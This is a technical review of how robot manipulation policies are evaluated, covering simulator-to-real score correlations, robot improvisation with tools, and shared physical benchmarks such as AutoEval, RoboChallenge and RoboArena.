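X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark with 44 simulated tasks, some involving memory, two-armed coordination and tools. The company tuned its simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres when given the same commands. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores "on a model trained only on real data". At the launch in October, *自变量发布 X2Real 仿真评测基准* (高, 2026) gave higher correlations, 0.96 for success rates and 0.99 for partial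 progress, but did not give the number of policies, tasks or trials.

The wording suggests that the 0.84 comes from a single model on several tasks. If so, it shows that tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality. Unlike the other correlations, it would not show whether simulation can be used to identify the better of two policies. X2Real also supplies nearly 300 hours of simulated demonstrations for fine-tuning, and the company's main results come from four fine-tuned policies. A correlation measured on a model trained only on real data may not apply to those policies, as SimFoundry's results for the drawer task show.

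### One set of policies in three simulators

Most teams validate only their own simulator, with their own tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* is more useful for comparing simulators because it tests the same five VLAs in SIMPLER and two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. It covers nine tabletop tasks, two of which SIMPLER lacked, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials.

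The researchers changed each task in four ways. They altered the lighting or image quality, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or substituted unfamiliar objects. The table gives averages over these changes, except that SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects:

| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
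| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |

These figures are lower than those PolaRiS and SimFoundry reported for their own systems. Scores under altered conditions may be harder to predict. The real scores are also less precise because there were only five trials for each policy, task and type of change.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of difficulty. The five policies ranked in the same order in VLA-Arena as on the real robot when instructions were reworded, but the rank correlation was zero when lighting and image quality were altered.

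The researchers also compared how much each change hurt the policies' performance. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by moved objects, while visual changes had very little effect. REALM reproduced this pattern fairly well. In VLA-Arena, moved objects hurt performance far more than unfamiliar ones. In SIMPLER, visual changes hurt it more than new wording, the reverse of the real result. A developer who used SIMPLER to decide what to improve might waste time making a policy less sensitive to lighting, which hardly affected performance on the real robot.

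Light fine-tuning in the simulator helped here too, raising REALM's Pearson correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and halving its MMRV. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it reproduced the effects of the four changes less accurately than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks, which would make them less sensitive to changes such as new wording. Jain and colleagues also found that too much simulated training lowered the correlation.

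To check whether small mismatches between simulated and real objects could explain the results, the researchers replaced a banana with five other foods, including a carrot, a cucumber and a hot dog. Success rates changed, but the policies stayed in the same order. The researchers conclude that a simulator's overall realism matters more than exact matches between objects. However, all six foods are long, thin and easy to grip in much the same way. A mismatch in the width of a spoon or the stiffness of its handle could easily matter more.

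### Simulators learned from video

A newer kind of simulator replaces the physics engine with a neural network trained on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with the commands it received. The network uses the most recent images and the policy's next command to predict the next image. The policy responds with another command, and the process repeats until the trial ends. The simulator stores no object positions for a script to check, so a person or another model has to judge success from the generated video.

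This approach could in principle work for materials that physics engines simulate badly. If the recordings show enough cloth, dough or running water, the network can learn how these usually look when a robot moves them, without anyone having to measure their properties.

The simulated scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* tracked the real ones well, but Jain and colleagues had less success when they tested Ctrl-World, an open video model, in their more varied scenes. When the robot touched objects, the model often generated events that made no physical sense, which made the videos hard to score. Ctrl-World's MMRV was 0.22, whereas the highest for any single PolaRiS scene was about 0.07. Jain and colleagues note that video models have done better in narrower settings, so the variety of scenes is a likely reason for the difference.

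The main weakness of these simulators is in predicting the results of actions unlike those in their training data, and improvisation consists largely of such actions. Recordings of robots contain many grasps but probably very few examples of a robot prying the lid off a tin with a spoon. If a robot tries this in the simulator, the network will still generate an image, and the image may show the lid coming off simply because that looks plausible. Each generated image also becomes an input for the next one, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the trial.

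A physics engine may have the wrong friction coefficient for the spoon, but researchers can measure the friction and correct it, and the engine applies the same laws of motion whether the robot grasps the spoon in a familiar way or uses it as a lever. A video model has no friction coefficient to correct. The obvious remedy is to train it on more recordings of robots using spoons as levers, but then that solution is no longer new to the model, and the next improvised action will pose the same problem.

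Training data could also make video models overestimate how often robots succeed. Researchers often train these models on demonstrations, in which a person usually guides the robot to success. A model trained on few failures may show a successful grasp where the real robot would narrowly miss. The slightly inflated scores in *Interactive World Simulator* fit this explanation but don't establish it.

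### Few policies with large differences between them

A correlation based on three policies can easily be high by luck. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of 0.91 or more would occur about one time in seven with three policies and one time in 60 with five. The chance that simulation would rank the policies in exactly the same order as reality by luck is one in six for three policies and one in 120 for five.

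Luck is less likely to explain a whole set of high correlations, such as SimFoundry's seven, but an individual correlation can depend on a single trial. On SimFoundry's bin task, the three policies had only one success between them in 75 simulated trials. That success came from π0.5, the best policy in reality, so the correlation was 0.91. If it had come from π0 instead, the correlation would have been about −0.10.

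Large differences in ability also raise the correlation. On SimFoundry's marker-in-cup task, the policies scored:

| | π0 | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40% | 28% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Simulated | 40% | 28% | 88% | 88% | 80% |

The correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.995, but most of it comes from the gap between two weak policies and three strong ones. Among the three strong policies alone, the correlation is 0.50. Their real scores differ by at most one success in 25 trials, so their real ranking is uncertain. In this experiment, the simulator separates weak policies from strong ones well. The experiment offers little evidence about whether it can also rank two similar versions of one policy, which developers often have to choose between.

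The size and direction of the error vary too. SimFoundry understated success by about 36 points on average for the fine-tuned policies on the three harder tasks. For the unmodified policies on the four easier tasks, the average error was only about one point because overstatements and understatements largely cancelled out. SimFoundry understated success by 15 points on the cup-in-bowl task and overstated it by eight on the table-clearing task. No single correction would therefore turn these simulated scores into real ones. A laboratory that needs a real-world success rate still has to run some physical trials, although it can combine them with simulated ones in a single estimate.

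### Whether any of this covers improvised tools

None of these correlations comes from a test of improvised tool use. The closest PolaRiS task is to scrub a frying pan with a yellow sponge. The instruction names the tool, and the robot gets full credit for moving the sponge into the pan, even if it doesn't scrub. SimFoundry's paired tasks involve placing objects and opening or closing drawers and bins, and MolmoSpaces compared real and simulated scores only for picking, opening and closing. X2Real's tool category covers everyday uses of tools such as hammers and brooms, and the benchmark supplies demonstrations of its tasks.

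The good results for picking and placing are weak evidence about improvised tools, because levering and scooping depend much more on accurate contact. VLA-Arena's results show that a simulator's accuracy can vary widely even between versions of the same tasks. Jain and colleagues themselves warn that PolaRiS covers only a small part of what RoboArena tests, and that soft objects and complex contact remain difficult to simulate.

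A paired experiment on improvisation would be hard to run now because the policies fail too often. In *RoboWits*, fine-tuned policies solved only 2% to 4% of the tasks in which the practised solution no longer worked. At that rate, 25 trials would produce about one success per policy or none, and the correlation would be as fragile as it was on SimFoundry's bin task. Ranawaka and colleagues chose separate sets of tasks for their unmodified and fine-tuned policies to avoid scores of zero.

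They also tried starting simulated trials partway through a task, for instance with the drawer already open. This raised the average correlation on the three harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95, although they were comparing part of a task in simulation with the whole task in reality. The method would be less useful for testing improvisation. If a trial of the cube-in-the-cup problem began with the spoon already in the robot's gripper, the robot would not have to work out that it needed one.

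## Creative problem-solving tried on physical robots

Researchers have had robots improvise with real objects for years, usually to show that a particular method works. Some of the success rates they report are far higher than those in RoboWits, but the figures measure different things, and people did much more of the work in the studies with high scores. For example, a program for building tools reached 97%, whereas fine-tuned policies solved fewer than 10% of the mutated RoboWits tasks in simulation.

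### Building a missing tool

Lakshmi Nair, Sonia Chernova and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed Robogyver, a program that makes a missing tool out of two other objects. In *Tool Macgyvering*, Nair, Balloch and Chernova (2019) used an early version to have a seven-jointed robot arm build three tools. As far as the researchers knew, no physical robot had built a tool before. The early versions didn't account for materials, so their designs sometimes included a hammer made of foam.

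Nair, Shrivatsav and Chernova (2020), in a sequel also called *Tool Macgyvering*, added a check of materials. A depth camera above the table records each object's visible surfaces, and neural networks estimate how well the object would serve as a tool's working end or handle. The robot then passes a handheld spectrometer over the objects to measure how strongly their surfaces reflect different wavelengths of light. Another network uses these readings to estimate whether the material suits the tool. The researchers chose the suitable materials in advance, such as metal or wood for a hammer head and foam for a squeegee.

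The program also checks whether the two parts can be joined. One part can pierce the other, as a screwdriver pierces foam, or grip it, as pliers grip a coin. Magnets can also hold the parts together at places the researchers specify.

Nair and Chernova (2020), in *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction*, built these checks into a planner that fits the new tool into a longer task, such as making a spatula and then flipping eggs with it. For a ladle made of a bowl and pliers, the score is

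$$p(\text{scoop}\mid\text{bowl})\cdot p(\text{handle}\mid\text{pliers}) + p(\text{suitable material}\mid\text{bowl})$$

where each $p$ is a network's confidence. If the three values were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, the score would be 0.72 + 0.95, or 1.67. The planner rejects a pair outright if its confidence in the material is below 0.6 or if the parts can't be joined, however suitable their shapes are.

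Both 2020 papers describe tests with 58 real objects and six tools: a hammer, a screwdriver, a ladle, a spatula, a rake and a squeegee. According to Gizzi and colleagues, the robot was a Kinova arm. The researchers put together ten sets of ten objects for each tool, for a total of 60 cases. They chose each set so that, in their judgement, only one of its 90 ordered pairs was correct.

The planner found the correct pair in 52 of the 60 cases, with no more than about eight failed attempts. It found all ten hammers and all ten ladles but only seven of the ten rakes. In the eight cases it missed, it had rejected the correct pair after misjudging a material or a joint. When Nair and Chernova let it return to rejected pairs and rank them by shape alone, it found the correct pair in all 60 cases, with up to about 39 failed attempts. Without any scoring, it averaged about 46 failed attempts per case.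 The 97% in the other paper means that the program found the correct pair in 58 of 60 cases. On average, it ranked that pair sixth out of about 100 possibilities.

All these figures measure the choice of parts, not how often the arm built a working tool and finished the job with it. Nair and Chernova say that physically joining the parts was not the focus of their paper. Most of the attempts they count were probably never made with real objects, since the comparison without scoring would by itself have required roughly 2,800 failed constructions.

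People also helped with the physical steps. Nair and colleagues spaced and turned the objects so the arm could grasp them easily, and programmed in advance the movements for using each tool. During scanning, a person pressed a key in an app to trigger the spectrometer, because the robot might have damaged the device by pressing its button too hard.

Having only one correct answer per set is a drawback in a test of creativity. If the program had proposed a workable pair that the researchers had overlooked, they would have counted it as a failure.

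Even so, using real objects revealed problems that are easy to miss in simulation. In a related test, the program had to find a single object to replace a missing tool. It ranked a closed metal can second for scooping because reflections made the can look hollow to the depth camera. KinDER's planner could not make this mistake because it receives the dimensions of every object from the simulator.

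### A hammer as a hook and a surfboard as a bridge

*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested RoboTool on six tasks, three with a Kinova Gen3 arm and three with a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. RoboTool uses GPT-4 in four steps. It first identifies what makes the task difficult, such as a gap too wide to cross. It then chooses objects and plans the actions, calculates target positions, and writes the code that controls the robot.

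Each task had ten runs in each setting:

| Task | Robot | Improvised solution | Successes, simulated | Successes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a milk carton | Arm | Pull it closer with a hammer | 9 | 7 |
| Grasp a distant can | Arm | Push it onto a strip of paper with a stick, then pull the paper | 7 | 7 |
| Press a distant button | Arm | Join magnetic blocks into a stick | 8 | 8 |
| Cross between two sofas | Go1 | Use a surfboard as a bridge | 10 | 7 |
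| Climb onto a sofa | Go1 | Use two boxes as steps | 10 | 8 |
| Lift a heavy cube | Go1 | Turn a surfboard and a yoga roller into a lever | 8 | 9 |
| All | | | 52 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The robots couldn't reach any of these goals without using objects as tools, so a success is good evidence that RoboTool found a workable way to use them. Xu and colleagues also checked whether it used tools unnecessarily. When the gap between the sofas was small enough to walk across, RoboTool mostly didn't use the surfboard. Without its first step, it tended to use tools even when it didn't need them.

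RoboTool had a 77% success rate on real robots, but it had less to do than the tasks suggest. It started with a written description of the objects' positions and sizes and the robot's limits, such as the widest gap it could cross, so it didn't have to discover those limits by failing and working out why. For the Go1, the researchers measured the objects beforehand and attached printed tags to them so that two fixed cameras could locate them. For the arm, software located the objects in camera images, but the researchers supplied the grasp points. They also corrected the grasp position for the hammer and scripted the order of the arm's movements in the can and button tasks.

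RoboTool still had to choose the objects, put the actions in order and calculate where everything should go. The can task took as many as 15 steps. This is a substantial test of planning, but it doesn't show how often a robot could solve these tasks from camera images alone.

Xu and colleagues' results also give little evidence about whether simulated scores predict real ones. They attribute the drop from 87% in simulation to 77% on real robots mainly to errors in perception and movement, such as the Go1 falling off a soft sofa. But they judged the Go1's "simulated" runs by examining the generated code, so those scores can't test whether a physics simulator predicts real performance. Across the six tasks, the simulated and real scores are almost uncorrelated (about −0.13), but one more success changes a task's score by ten percentage points, so the correlation isn't very informative.

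Xu and colleagues ran only the complete system on the real robots. They excluded four simpler versions because of their low scores in simulation, where the best of the four succeeded 42% of the time. It is therefore unknown whether the versions would rank in the same order on a real robot. They also classified the simulated failures as wrong tools, wrong plans or wrong numbers, but gave no such breakdown for the 14 physical failures.

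### Designing a new tool

In *VLMgineer* (2025), a vision-language model designs a new tool instead of finding a use for the objects at hand. The model writes code that describes the tool's shape and the robot's movements, and an evolutionary search improves the two together.

Designing a new tool is also creative problem solving, but the robot no longer has to make do with existing objects. If it needs to reach a milk carton, it can have a hook of exactly the right length, so it doesn't have to notice that a hammer would do. Physical testing is harder, though, because somebody has to make each tool and attach it to the robot, and a failure could come from a bad design or a badly made copy. If designs are chosen in a simulator, the search could also select ones that work only because of the simulator's errors, which makes testing the finished tool more important.

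### Three RoboWits tasks on a real robot

Lin and colleagues ran a much larger physical test, using cameras and a learned policy instead of written descriptions and ready-made skills. They chose three tasks with different kinds of physics: inserting a cylinder (contact between solid objects), steadying an egg (grains) and getting water into a mug (liquid). For each task, they fine-tuned the VLA π0 on 200 demonstrations they had collected on a real robot, then ran 50 trials of the original task and 20 of each of its five to seven mutations. For comparison, they trained π0 on 200 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it in the simulator.

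| Task | Original, simulated | Original, real | Mutations, simulated | Mutations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a cylinder | 22% | 30% | 8% | 12% |
| Steady an egg | 8% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Get water into a mug | 26% | 35% | 10% | 4% |

Some of these figures must be approximate or come from a different number of trials, since 15% and 35% of 50 are not whole numbers. The real objects also differed slightly from the simulated ones, with a different pitcher and a kiwifruit in place of the egg.

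The main finding in simulation, that success rates drop from original tasks to mutations, also held on the real robot. In all three tasks, the success rate on mutations was less than half the rate on the original. Simulator errors therefore can't be the only reason policies do badly on mutations, at least for π0 on these tasks.

Success on the original tasks was 7 to 9 percentage points higher on the real robot, so Lin and colleagues suspect that their simulator makes the tasks too hard. This is plausible, but the difference is only about four successes in 50 trials for each task. The two versions of π0 also learned from different demonstrations, and the real ones may have been better if people can steer a real robot more skilfully than a simulated one. Lin and colleagues' explanation also doesn't fit the mutated mug tasks very well, because success there was lower on the real robot (4%)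 than in simulation (10%).

This design also differs from the paired experiments with PolaRiS and SimFoundry, which ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots. It used a single VLA, with a separate version for each setting. The results can show whether a finding from simulation recurs on a real robot, but not whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

The check leaves the success rate for improvisation unclear. Lin and colleagues report one average for all the mutations of each task. That average may combine pivots, the only mutations that block the practised solution, with traps and irrelevant objects. The physical success rates of 3% to 12% could therefore come largely from mutations that the robot could solve by repeating what it had practised.

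### One shelf in KinDER

Huang and colleagues describe a single physical example for KinDER. The task is for a TidyBot++, a wheeled robot with an arm, to pick up objects from the ground and put them on a tight shelf.

Overhead cameras measured the position of the robot's base, and the robot's own sensors measured its joint angles and gripper state. Detection software drew a box around each object in the camera image. The centre of the box gave the object's position, and the size of the box gave the object's dimensions except height, which was fixed. The researchers used these measurements to recreate the scene in the simulator. KinDER's bilevel planner, which combines hand-written skills, then found a plan in the simulated scene, and the real robot carried it out one waypoint at a time.

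The example shows that a camera-based system can supply the list of objects and dimensions that KinDER's planner needs, at least for simple shapes.

The real-robot example doesn't measure how well simulation agrees with reality, because Huang and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or a success rate. In simulation, the planner succeeded in every trial of the shelf task with one object. Even if it succeeded in only 50% of attempts on a real robot, any one of those successes would make an equally good example.

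Even a reliable success rate for this planner would not show whether the simulator ranks methods correctly, because a ranking requires at least two methods. In simulation, GPT-5.2 with worked examples succeeded 55% of the time on the same task. Running both GPT-5.2 and the planner repeatedly on the real shelf would begin to test the ranking. Huang and colleagues wanted to show that their environments correspond to real problems, and they describe the work as an initial experiment.

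Putting an object on a shelf doesn't require very precise physics or a tool, so the example gives no information about the simulated sweeping, scooping or hooking in KinDER's other environments.

### How much of the work the robots did

The studies' success rates are easier to interpret alongside what people provided:

| Study | Tasks | Amount of testing | Result | Provided by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
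| Robogyver, 2020 | 6 tools | 60 sets of real objects | Correct pair found in 58 sets | Suitable materials, convenient object positions, movements |
| RoboTool | 6 | 60 physical runs | 46 successes | Robot's limits, basic skills, grasp points or tags, some paths |
| RoboWits check | 3, plus 5 to 7 mutations of each | 150 physical trials of originals, 300 to 420 of mutations | 15% to 35% on originals, 3% to 12% on mutations | 200 demonstrations per task |
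| KinDER example | 1 | No count given | No rate given | Skills, fixed object heights |

RoboTool's 77% and the RoboWits result of 3% to 12% measure different abilities. RoboTool gave GPT-4 a set of working skills and precise information about the scene, so GPT-4 mainly had to plan. π0 had to interpret camera images and produce the movements, and it had been trained only on the original tasks. The tasks also differ, so the gap in scores can't show how much harder controlling the robot is than planning.

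In each of these studies, the researchers chose the physical tasks for testing their own method or benchmark. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but the success rate is then a poor estimate of how the system would do on a new problem. RoboTool, for example, used a special grasp correction for the hammer. Without a similar adjustment, the arm might have failed with another awkwardly shaped object even if GPT-4 had chosen the right one. A published set of six tasks also doesn't show how many others the researchers tried and abandoned.

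Robogyver and RoboTool both used seven-jointed Kinova arms, but as with the physical studies in the 2022 survey, their success rates don't show which method works better. Robogyver had to assemble tools from 58 household objects, while RoboTool had to retrieve a milk carton, grasp a can and press a button, and the two studies counted success differently. Running RoboTool on Robogyver's objects would be a better way to compare the methods than using their published scores.

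The demonstrations show that ordinary robot arms can carry out some improvised solutions, including a few that current simulated benchmarks exclude. RoboTool's arm pressed the button with a stick made of magnetic blocks, and Robogyver can make a squeegee by pushing a screwdriver into foam. The RoboWits task generator doesn't allow magnets, and its ban on damaging objects would probably rule out the squeegee too. RoboTool also shows that, as early as 2023, a language model could often find a workable use for everyday objects when given an accurate description of them and a robot with suitable skills.

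## Physical benchmarks shared between laboratories

Shared physical benchmarks are meant to remove the differences in tasks, objects and scoring that make studies such as Robogyver and RoboTool hard to compare. Some give every laboratory the same objects, some bring the robots together for an event, and some run every laboratory's policies on the same machines. The more recent RoboArena lets each laboratory choose its own tasks and standardises only how it compares two policies. Several of these benchmarks appeared after the 2022 survey, but nearly all their tasks test skills that robots can practise in advance.

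### Shared objects and kits

The simplest approach is for every laboratory to use the same objects. The YCB set, which researchers at Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley introduced in 2015, contains 77 everyday items, such as a pitcher, a hammer, a power drill and boxes of food, and comes with 3D scans for use in simulation. The set fixes the size, weight and surface of each object, but laboratories use it with whatever robot, cameras and table they have. Two teams that report how often their robots pick up the YCB hammer may therefore have tested them on quite different problems.

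The task boards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also standardize the task. They hold parts common in factory assembly, such as pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, and some versions add belts and cables. NIST publishes the designs so that any laboratory can build a board and count how many parts its robot inserts or removes. Laboratories can use different robots, so a high score may come from a better gripper rather than a better policy.

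FurnitureBench (2023) also standardizes the robot. Participants 3D-print the parts of eight small pieces of furniture, set up a Franka arm and cameras according to a manual, and can train on a shared collection of more than 5,000 demonstrations. In principle, only the policy then differs between laboratories.

A manual can't control everything. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoEval* that laboratories find it hard to reproduce a set-up accurately even with the same objects and hardware, because policies are sensitive to lighting and camera angles. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboArena* that strictly standardised benchmarks, including YCB and FurnitureBench, usually have a narrow set of tasks and scenes, which makes them a poor test of policies meant to work anywhere.

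### Competitions

A contest gives all the robots the same course, objects and judges. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the best-known one, the DARPA Robotics Challenge. In its 2015 finals, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through a mock disaster site. The robot had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble or debris and climb stairs. DARPA also set an eighth task without announcing it in advance. On one of the two days, the robot had to move a plug from one socket to another. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and a South Korean team from KAIST won in under 45 minutes.

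Human operators sent the robots commands over a deliberately unreliable connection. When a robot completed the surprise task, an operator may well have worked out how to do it, so the contest compared human-robot teams.

The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, were much larger. *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* (McAllen, 2026) reports that 666 teams from 16 countries took part with about 2,000 robots. The events included football, dance and table tennis, as well as tasks modelled on household work, hotel service and firefighting. The last three are closer to physical problem-solving than a sprint is, but a team that knows the scenario beforehand can rehearse it.

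A contest can test only as many entrants as its robot time allows. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an organiser's account, describes a contest called OVMM in which a robot had to find household objects named in everyday words and move them. About 60 teams submitted a method, but the organisers tested only three of the methods on a real robot, and only briefly. They spent much of their time fixing simulator bugs and found it very hard to set tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. Setting the difficulty is likely to be a bigger problem for improvisation, where success rates start out close to zero.

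### Robots that reset and score themselves

A permanent test station avoids the limits of a one-day event, but somebody has to put the objects back after every trial. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison that took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work to evaluate one VLA, OpenVLA, against other policies. With their system, AutoEval, the robot does most of this work.

A user picks a task, enters the internet address of a computer running the policy, and joins a queue. In each trial, the policy controls the arm for a set number of steps. A vision-language model then answers a question about the final camera image, such as whether the drawer is open. A separate reset policy undoes the result, for instance by closing the drawer, and another classifier checks that the scene is ready. If repeated resets fail or a motor won't restart, the system messages a person on call.

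Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. The researchers record about 1,000 images of successes and failures for the classifier and steer the arm through about 100 resets. They then fine-tune existing models on these recordings.

Zhou and colleagues built three stations with inexpensive WidowX arms and a fixed lamp over each. The five tasks were opening a drawer, closing it, putting a plastic eggplant in a sink or a basket, and folding a cloth. They tested six policies with 50 trials per task, and the automatic scores correlated at 0.942 with scores from human-run trials. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking error where lower is better, was 0.015. The SIMPLER simulator predicted the human-run results less reliably. For example, the Open-π0 policy did very badly at putting the simulated eggplant in the sink but usually succeeded with the real one.

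In a 24-hour run, one station completed about 850 trials and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that such a run would require three minutes of human work instead of about 16 hours. They expect about 19 useful hours a day, because the station would sit idle until someone could help, especially at night.

AutoEval's automatic scores contain some errors. A check of 50 trials on the sink task found three wrongly counted as successes, apparently because the reset had failed. AutoEval also discards and repeats any trial in which a motor fails, and many of these failures happened because the arm had hit something hard. A policy that bangs the arm into the sink therefore gets another attempt, whereas a human tester might have recorded a failure.

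Some tasks need no reset policy. On armnet, anyone can submit a policy for 20 trials on a two-armed robot that has to press a green button and then a yellow one. The buttons spring back by themselves, and the panel registers whether the robot has pressed them.

Both systems keep the robot, scene and scoring fixed and vary only the policy. They also depend on tasks that a robot or a spring can undo. A robot can close a drawer again, but it would have much more trouble drying the table after the cube-in-the-cup problem.

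### RoboChallenge

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps human testers, which allows a wider range of tasks. The service, from the company Dexmal and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, started with ten robots of four types. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, with ten trials of each. Users can fine-tune their policies on up to 1,000 demonstrations per task.

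The policy runs on the user's own computer, which requests camera images and sends back movements over the internet. Users don't have to hand over their model or get it to work on someone else's machine. But the organisers can't verify what controls the robot. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that a user could substitute a different model or a human operator, and they rely on users to be honest.

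Testers award up to ten points per trial for progress. On the drawer task, the robot gets two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning to its starting position, which isn't required for success. Testers deduct half a point for each retry, so a successful trial with many retries can score less than one with no retries that fails at the last moment.

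The table shows some of the results from October 2025. Each policy had separate fine-tuning for every task.

| Task | π0.5, success | π0.5, progress (of 100) | π0, success | π0, progress (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three bowls | 100% | 99.5 | 100% | 98.5 |
| Scan a code with a hand-held scanner | 50% | 55 | 30% | 27.5 |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a broom | 20% | 46 | 10% | 27 |
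| Wipe a table with a tissue and throw it away | 0% | 46 | 0% | 35 |
| Water a plant with a kettle | 0% | 36.5 | 0% | 0 |

Neither policy ever succeeded on the last two tasks, but their progress points differed. Over all 30 tasks, π0.5 succeeded about 43% of the time and π0 28%. A version of π0.5 trained on all the tasks for one type of robot together, with about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded 18% of the time.

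The best policies today are probably well ahead of these figures. π0.5 is only 15th in a ranking that NVIDIA publishes for a simulated benchmark and says correlates strongly with RoboArena's.

### Blind comparisons at seven institutions

RoboArena lets scenes differ between laboratories instead of recreating the same one in each. Atreya and colleagues reasoned that a policy meant for any kitchen or office should be tested in many different ones, and that a comparison is still fair if both policies are tested in the same scene on the same day. They organised a network of seven academic institutions that all had the same robot platform, DROID, which consists of a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and several cameras on a movable table.

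A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator their network addresses but not their names. The evaluator arranges whatever objects are available, makes up an instruction and runs the first policy. They then restore the scene as closely as possible and run the second. Afterwards, they give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred, and explain why. For the next comparison, they can change the objects, the lighting and the task.

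The network also needs to give people a reason to test one another's policies, so evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have their own policy compared elsewhere. Before a new policy goes out to the network, a specially trained evaluator tries it in a few scenes, ready to stop the arm if it moves dangerously.

The first round covered seven policies that worked in unfamiliar scenes without fine-tuning, with 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The project has continued, and RoboArena's Hugging Face page lists a data release from early 2026.

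### From preferences to a ranking

The standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$. The probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B depends only on the difference between their abilities:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A program searches for the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, or odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C equally often. The model multiplies the odds and predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. It can rank A above C even if nobody has compared them directly. The Elo system in chess uses a similar calculation to update ratings after each game.

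The basic model treats all comparisons alike, although on a very easy or very hard task two policies may do equally well. Atreya and colleagues therefore added an estimate of difficulty. Their model sorts comparisons into categories $t$, each with a difficulty $\tau_t$ and a share $\nu_t$ of all comparisons. It also gives each policy an adjustment $\psi$ for every category, since one policy may be better at folding and another at stacking. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the formula is

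$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big]$$

The first $\sigma$ is the chance that A solves the task, and the bracket is the chance that B doesn't. If A solves a task 60% of the time and B 40%, A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%. If the rates are 95% and 90%, A alone succeeds in 9.5% and B alone in 4.5%, and in the other 86% both succeed or both fail. A comparison on the easier task therefore provides much less information about which policy is better. The full model also allows for ties.

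The program isn't given a description of the tasks, so it infers the categories from the preferences alone. By default it uses 60 categories, so it has to fit more than 500 numbers to 612 comparisons. A penalty on large values keeps this manageable, but the individual categories probably don't mean much.

Atreya and colleagues found that the ranking from the comparisons matched the one from average progress scores in all 4,284 trials better than a conventional test's ranking did. The conventional test used 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The advantage over the conventional test may be somewhat exaggerated because the full set of trials came from the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons and included the compared trials themselves, whereas the conventional test had not covered those scenes. But Atreya and colleagues also wanted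 to show this limitation of conventional tests, since a policy's users will work in scenes the tests didn't cover.

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't agree with the progress scores, usually because one policy had moved more confidently or needed fewer attempts. In one case, both policies took an object out of a bowl, and the evaluator preferred the one that put it down next to the bowl because this was "the more natural thing to do". That seems sensible for everyday tasks, but in a test of improvisation, a preference for natural behaviour could count against an unusual solution that works, so evaluators would need a stricter rule.

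Because evaluators choose the tasks, RoboArena can't easily isolate the effect of one change, such as moving a camera. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests for that. They haven't studied what would happen if some evaluators deliberately gave misleading preferences.

### RoboColosseum

RoboColosseum, a project with Hugging Face announced in autumn 2026, would be much larger than any of these. In *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, O'Shei (2026) reports that it offers access to more than 100 robots in 140 environments. The robots include Unitree G1 humanoids, Franka arms and the small SO-101 arms that armnet also uses. The partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of evaluation and publish every trial, including failures.

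The robots and environments describe the project's capacity, and the 10,000 hours are planned. O'Shei doesn't report any results or the number of completed trials, or explain how the project will choose tasks, reset scenes or score attempts. RoboColosseum is easy to confuse with RoboColiseum, a simulated platform that more than 40 teams had used by August, according to 机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026).

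If a trial took two minutes including the reset, 10,000 hours would allow 300,000 trials, about 70 times as many as RoboArena's first round. Ten trials in each of the 140 environments would take about 47 hours per policy, so the project could test roughly 210 policies. But a humanoid and a small table-top arm can't attempt the same tasks, so many policies would run in only some of the environments and their averages wouldn't be comparable.

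O'Shei thinks the published failures could be more useful than another ranking because training data rarely includes slips and dropped objects, so policies don't learn to recover from them. The recordings could also help researchers who study improvisation to tell bad strategies from clumsy execution, as Lin and colleagues did for RoboWits. Most physical studies don't publish enough recordings for anyone else to do this.

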